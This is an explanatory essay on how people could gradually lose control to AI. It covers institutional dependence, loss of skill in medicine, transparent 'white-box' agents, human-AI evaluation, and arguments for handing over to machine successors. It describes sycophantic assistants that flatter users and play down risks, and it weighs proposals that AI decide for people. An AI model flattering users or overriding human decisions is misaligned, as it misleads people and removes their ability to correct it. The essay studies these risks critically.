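Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without a machine revolt. Economies, states and cultures now serve human interests fairly well, partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers, civil servants and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

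Institutions look after people partly because they need their work and thought, and they lose this reason as AI replaces both. Voting and consumer choice may also weaken, because people with less economic power have less money to spend and less political influence. Institutions could then pursue growth or security in ways that harm people, even if no AI system tried to gain power.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less reason to listen to them. Suppose people's work provides 60 of a government's 100 units of revenue, so that a general strike threatens 60 per cent of the budget. If AI companies then raise total revenue to 600 while people's work still provides 60, the same strike threatens only 10 per cent. The government has less need to treat its citizens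 well, even though it can now afford to treat them much better.

Elections could continue even as politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People would still be sovereign in name, but their representatives might be in the same position as the official with 400 claims.

Competition could push companies and countries to hand over more decisions to AI than they would like, because those that insist on human decisions may fall behind those that don't. If people lose influence in one area, they can also lose it in others, since economic power shapes culture and politics, which also shape the economy. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, which they count as an existential catastrophe.

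### Would people let it happen?

The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes by someone who had spent a couple of days on the paper. It objects that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. Owners who know nothing about investing could let AI manage their money.

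This is a good reason to doubt that humanity as a whole would become poor, but owning something is different from controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name, but the King can't decide how the government spends it. Ownership also depends on a state that protects it. A worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas someone who lives entirely on investments could lose everything if the state stopped enforcing property rights.

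The history of the monarchy also counts against the idea of a quiet decline. English kings noticed that they were losing power and fought to keep it. Parliament needed a civil war, an execution and a revolution to establish its supremacy. If people today saw machines taking over their institutions, they might fight too.

According to the notes, it is especially hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies could lose control of AI systems that were truthful and did what these leaders wanted. Only a few dozen people might need to agree to limit their competition, and their own AI advisers would warn them of the danger. The notes therefore predict that power will end up with a small group of people. Their rough guess is that a future in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned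 AI, which pursues goals people did not intend.

If that guess is right, some people would still decide what happens, but most would have no part in it. The objection is therefore a much stronger argument that humans would keep control than that democracy would survive.

The notes also attempt a more convincing version of the threat. In this scenario, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of other firms adapt the leaders' models for customers. People prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies sell more of those. Customers who insist on the truth use AI less, and their share of the economy shrinks. Nobody seizes power, but more and more resources go to activities that benefit no one. This version requires AI that is unreliable but not rebellious. According to the notes, such a state probably would not last, because people would set millions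 of very capable AI systems to work on making AI more reliable.

Some people would also resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest and political conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison, in which an inventor opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

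Expectations about AI can also change society before the technology does, just as a sound bank can fail because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that happens because people expect the technological singularity soon. The most serious disruption might then come from conflict over AI, years before any machine could run a country.

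Jedlička is probably right that any decline in human influence would be uneven and disputed. But strikes and protests work best while institutions still need people, as the tax example shows. This weakens another suggestion in the notes, that people can deal with the problem as it develops because it would develop slowly. By waiting, they would understand the problem better but might have less power to address it.

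### Do people keep the skill to judge?

Even someone with enough time and authority can't correct a machine if they have forgotten how to do the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure.

In August 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at several centres that had introduced this software. They compared procedures done without AI before and after its introduction. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 earlier procedures but in 22.4 per cent of 648 later ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

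That would be a serious loss of skill, since the doctors were missing adenomas they would previously have found in about one patient in seventeen. But nobody assigned the doctors or the two periods at random, so something else could have changed too. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats single before-and-after comparisons as a signal for further research, not as proof.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures at three clinics. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, because the Norwegian registry records this without waiting for laboratory results.

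| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they were using it, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it. Among the experienced doctors, three found polyps more often at the end than at the start, and three found them less often.

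Yuichi Mori worked on both colonoscopy studies, and both may be right. Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using AI for some of their patients, while Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors who no longer had it. Doctors might become less attentive while they expect help and recover once they know it isn't coming. Pedersen and colleagues mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the screen when they had AI assistance.

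The Norwegian trial is also less reassuring than it looks. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 per cent to roughly 23 per cent, almost as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. The less experienced doctors had gained well over a year of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss. Some of them did very few procedures in that phase, and one did only 14. The trial had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout.

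Losing some unaided skill could still be worthwhile. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the share of procedures where doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. If AI raises that share by 14.4 points when doctors use it, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when they don't, patients benefit overall once doctors use AI in about 30 per cent of procedures. But AI didn't measurably help the experienced doctors in Norway, so any loss of skill would leave their patients worse off.

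In breast screening, the gain from AI is better established. A Swedish trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI support. With AI, the clinics found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. The trial shows that radiologists working with AI can do better for patients, but not how well they would notice if the AI began to fail.

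Other experiments suggest that they might not notice. The review describes studies in which people read scans much less accurately when the AI gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another trial, wrong advice misled doctors even though they had been trained in how AI works. These studies are small or have other weaknesses, and they can't establish how large the problem is in ordinary practice. Not everyone relies on AI too much, since the French kidney specialists trusted GPT-5 too little.

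Fischer distinguishes "tools for living" from "tools for learning". A calculator is harmless to an accountant who already understands percentages but may prevent a child from learning them. Similarly, doctors who train with AI from their first day may never acquire the skill that their teachers risk losing. The colonoscopy studies can't test for this, because even the least experienced doctors in Norway had done at least 100 procedures before the trial.

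### Agents that people can follow

Some of these problems may come from how companies build AI, and better designs could reduce them. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the economist Gabriel Unger and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reject the idea that AI naturally develops towards replacing people. They accept that automation is sometimes good but think AI research devotes too much effort to it, partly for economic reasons and partly because of the culture of computer science.

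One of their proposals is the "white-box agent", which shows its sources, assumptions, methods, uncertainties and intermediate work. Most agents today deliver a finished product, and even when users can see the steps, these may differ greatly from how a person would do the task. A lawyer who gives an agent a contract at nine and returns at five can only accept, reject or redo the result. With a white-box agent, she could see at ten that it had assumed her client would never accept late payment, and correct that assumption before it affected every other clause.

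Unger and Narayanan illustrate the difference with software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer translates it into binary files, which people can't. They imagine a world without public source code, where companies had trained coding agents to produce the binary files directly. Programmers could test whether a program worked but couldn't easily understand or change it, so the agents would replace them instead of amplifying what they could do.

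People can follow the work of coding agents partly because programmers have published enormous records of how they build and revise software. Few such records exist for law, medicine or most of science. A model trained on a thousand Renaissance paintings, without any sketches or corrections, might produce a convincing painting but couldn't explain how to make one. To build white-box agents for other professions, companies would have to record how people do the work as well as what they produce.

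Companies are already collecting these records. Mercor specialises in them, and Meta studies its own employees at work. Unger and Narayanan point out that companies often want the records to automate the jobs, even though the same data could help people work with AI. For example, a detailed record of how a lawyer revises contracts can help build an agent that explains its revisions to her, or one that revises contracts without her.

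*Interaction, Process, Infrastructure* (2025) makes a related proposal to treat the process of working together as a separate layer of the system, which people and agents could both inspect and revise as their goals changed. Such a shared plan might list what the agent has done, what it will do next and which decisions the lawyer still has to make.

Being able to see an agent's steps doesn't guarantee control over it, though. If an agent takes 1,000 steps and the lawyer needs 30 seconds to understand each, she needs more than eight hours to follow one task. The agent has to help her find the few steps that matter, so she depends on its judgement of which those are. A link to the right page was enough for law students reviewing debt cases because each check took seconds. Longer chains of reasoning will be harder to condense without hiding mistakes.

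Unger and Narayanan also want agents that are fast enough for live collaboration. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, they argue, you would at best be delegating, not having a conversation. If the lawyer takes a minute to consider each reply, she can complete about 23 exchanges in an eight-hour day with a 20-minute wait, and about 410 with a 10-second wait. With the shorter wait, she could try out a clause, see its effect on the rest of the contract and change her mind while she still remembered why she had wanted it.

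### High automation with high human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that more automation doesn't have to mean less control for the user, though designers often assume it does. Tong describes his framework as a chart with two separate scales, one for how much the computer does and one for how much the person controls. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control over when it opens, while a bicycle is the opposite. Shneiderman wants designers to aim for a high level of both.

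A digital camera, for example, measures the light, steadies the image and processes the colours automatically, but the photographer chooses the subject and the moment and can adjust the settings. Shneiderman wants people to think of AI as this kind of "supertool" rather than as a teammate, so that it stays clear who is responsible for the result.

The camera shows that automation and control can rise together, but a supertool gives people effective control only if they can judge its results in time to change them. A photographer sees the picture at once and can take another if she doesn't like it. Many AI systems lack this advantage. The official with 400 benefit claims can't tell from the screen whether a recommendation is right, and a later correction can't undo the month that a wrongly refused family spent without the money.

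Fischer makes a similar distinction between adaptive systems, which change their behaviour to suit the user, and adaptable systems, which the user can change. An adaptive assistant might learn that the official usually approves claims and stop showing her the doubtful ones. An adaptable assistant would let her choose which claims to see. Fischer expects the important question to be who decides which work people do and which work machines do.

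### Testing the pair

Companies will find it easier to build these systems if they can measure which ones work. In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson propose that researchers test people and AI together much more often, instead of testing AI models alone. Developers try to improve whatever score their rivals and customers look at, so if every test leaves people out, developers have little reason to make a model easier to understand or correct.

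The choice of test can change which model looks better. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models for a task on which people score 70 without AI.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 90 | 85 |
| Person with the model | 88 | 92 |
| Same person a year later, without the model | 65 | 72 |

A ranks higher when the models are tested alone, but B is better for a hospital where doctors make the decisions, because it achieves synergy and the doctors become slightly better at working without it. The last row goes beyond the basic proposal, but a hospital needs it to know whether its staff could still cope if the model failed. *Augmentation or erosion?* similarly recommends measuring doctors' performance both with and without AI.

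Testing human-AI pairs is slower and more expensive than testing models, because people need payment and rest and can't repeat a task as if they had never seen it. The result also depends on which people take part. A fair test may show that the pair does worse than the model alone, as happened in several of the medical trials.

### Can these designs survive competition?

Unger and Narayanan hope much of the change can come from the market. They report that a small but growing number of businesses are now interested in collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. If human-AI pairs do better work, companies can choose them out of self-interest, and no government has to decide which kind of AI to support.

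But live collaboration may increase the pressure to remove the person. If the lawyer waits 20 minutes for each reply and then thinks for a minute, removing her makes the work only 1.05 times as fast. If the agent replies in 10 seconds, removing her makes the work seven times as fast, because her minute takes up most of each exchange. Although fast agents give her more control today, they also give her employer a stronger reason to test whether the agent can work without her.

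The market can therefore protect human control only where people improve the result enough to make up for the delay. Elsewhere, people would need rules that apply to all competitors, so that a company doesn't lose business by keeping its human reviewers. The effect of those rules would depend heavily on what they require. A law that requires a signature on every benefits decision leads to the official with 72 seconds per claim, while requiring a 20-minute check would force the office to employ 17 officials instead of one. The law could instead require reviewers to catch a certain share of planted mistakes, which would leave the office free to find a cheaper method that works.

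Paying seventeen salaries may be reasonable when a mistake leaves a family without money. The office could also use a second AI system to find the doubtful claims, and other AI systems could audit both, but the people in charge would still need a way to tell when all the systems had made the same mistake. Competition between countries is harder to manage, because no government can impose its rules on a rival. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is strongest here, and neither white-box agents nor better tests remove this problem.

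### Must people be useful to matter?

So far, the case for human control has mostly been that people catch mistakes or know what they want. Some researchers think people should accept losing control if machines become better at everything. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, and that people could be as content to give way to them as parents are to their children. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which machines learn from rewards), said in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for such a handover and not resist it.

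This view has some appeal, because most people don't want their grandchildren to obey them forever, and a future can be good even if the people now alive don't direct it. But parents usually care about their children's happiness as well as their achievements. If the machines that replaced us felt nothing, they might spread across the galaxy and make discoveries that nobody enjoyed. Machines with feelings would have a claim to good treatment, and perhaps to a share in decisions, but not obviously a right to take over.

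How people lost control would matter too. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that a future under machine successors could be good for human values, but that this would probably be very hard to achieve, especially if people lose control by accident. The parents in Moravec's analogy choose to give way after years of bringing up the child, whereas under gradual disempowerment people might discover only afterwards what kind of successor they had.

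In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to the comparison behind the successor view. She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a machine without self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become "superhuman" just by solving problems faster. She wanted him to admit that superhuman speed or accuracy is different from being more than human. She thinks calling such machines superhuman teaches people to value themselves as problem-solvers and to overlook what they care about most in being human.

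Vallor is confident that AI is "dark inside", which nobody can prove, and her low opinion of what AI could do in 2024 is now badly out of date. But her main point doesn't depend on machines being weak. Nobody thinks a grandmother matters less because a phone plays better chess than she does, and an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't change that. Although Vallor rejects the word "superhuman", she agrees with Bengio that dangerous AI systems need much better governance.

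People already have authority over others who are more capable. A patient can refuse an operation that her surgeon recommends, and elected ministers give orders to generals who know far more about war. The patient has this right because it is her body and her life, and she may care more about spending the summer at home than about living a year longer. The surgeon can tell her what each choice is likely to bring, but his skill doesn't entitle him to choose for her.

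*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people whose AI is much wiser than they are might be like a ten-year-old who wants to make big decisions, and that not letting the AI decide could be a grave mistake. Parents are sometimes right to overrule their children, but they have to act for the child's benefit, a court can remove them if they don't, and the child will grow up and take over. An AI that decided for people would need a similar check, and people might never grow wise enough to take over from it.

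People can also have a right to decide without being able to use it. The patient couldn't overpower the surgeon, so her right to refuse depends on nurses, hospital managers and judges who would take her side if he ignored it. If machines did all those jobs too, her right would last only as long as the machines upheld it or people could still replace them.
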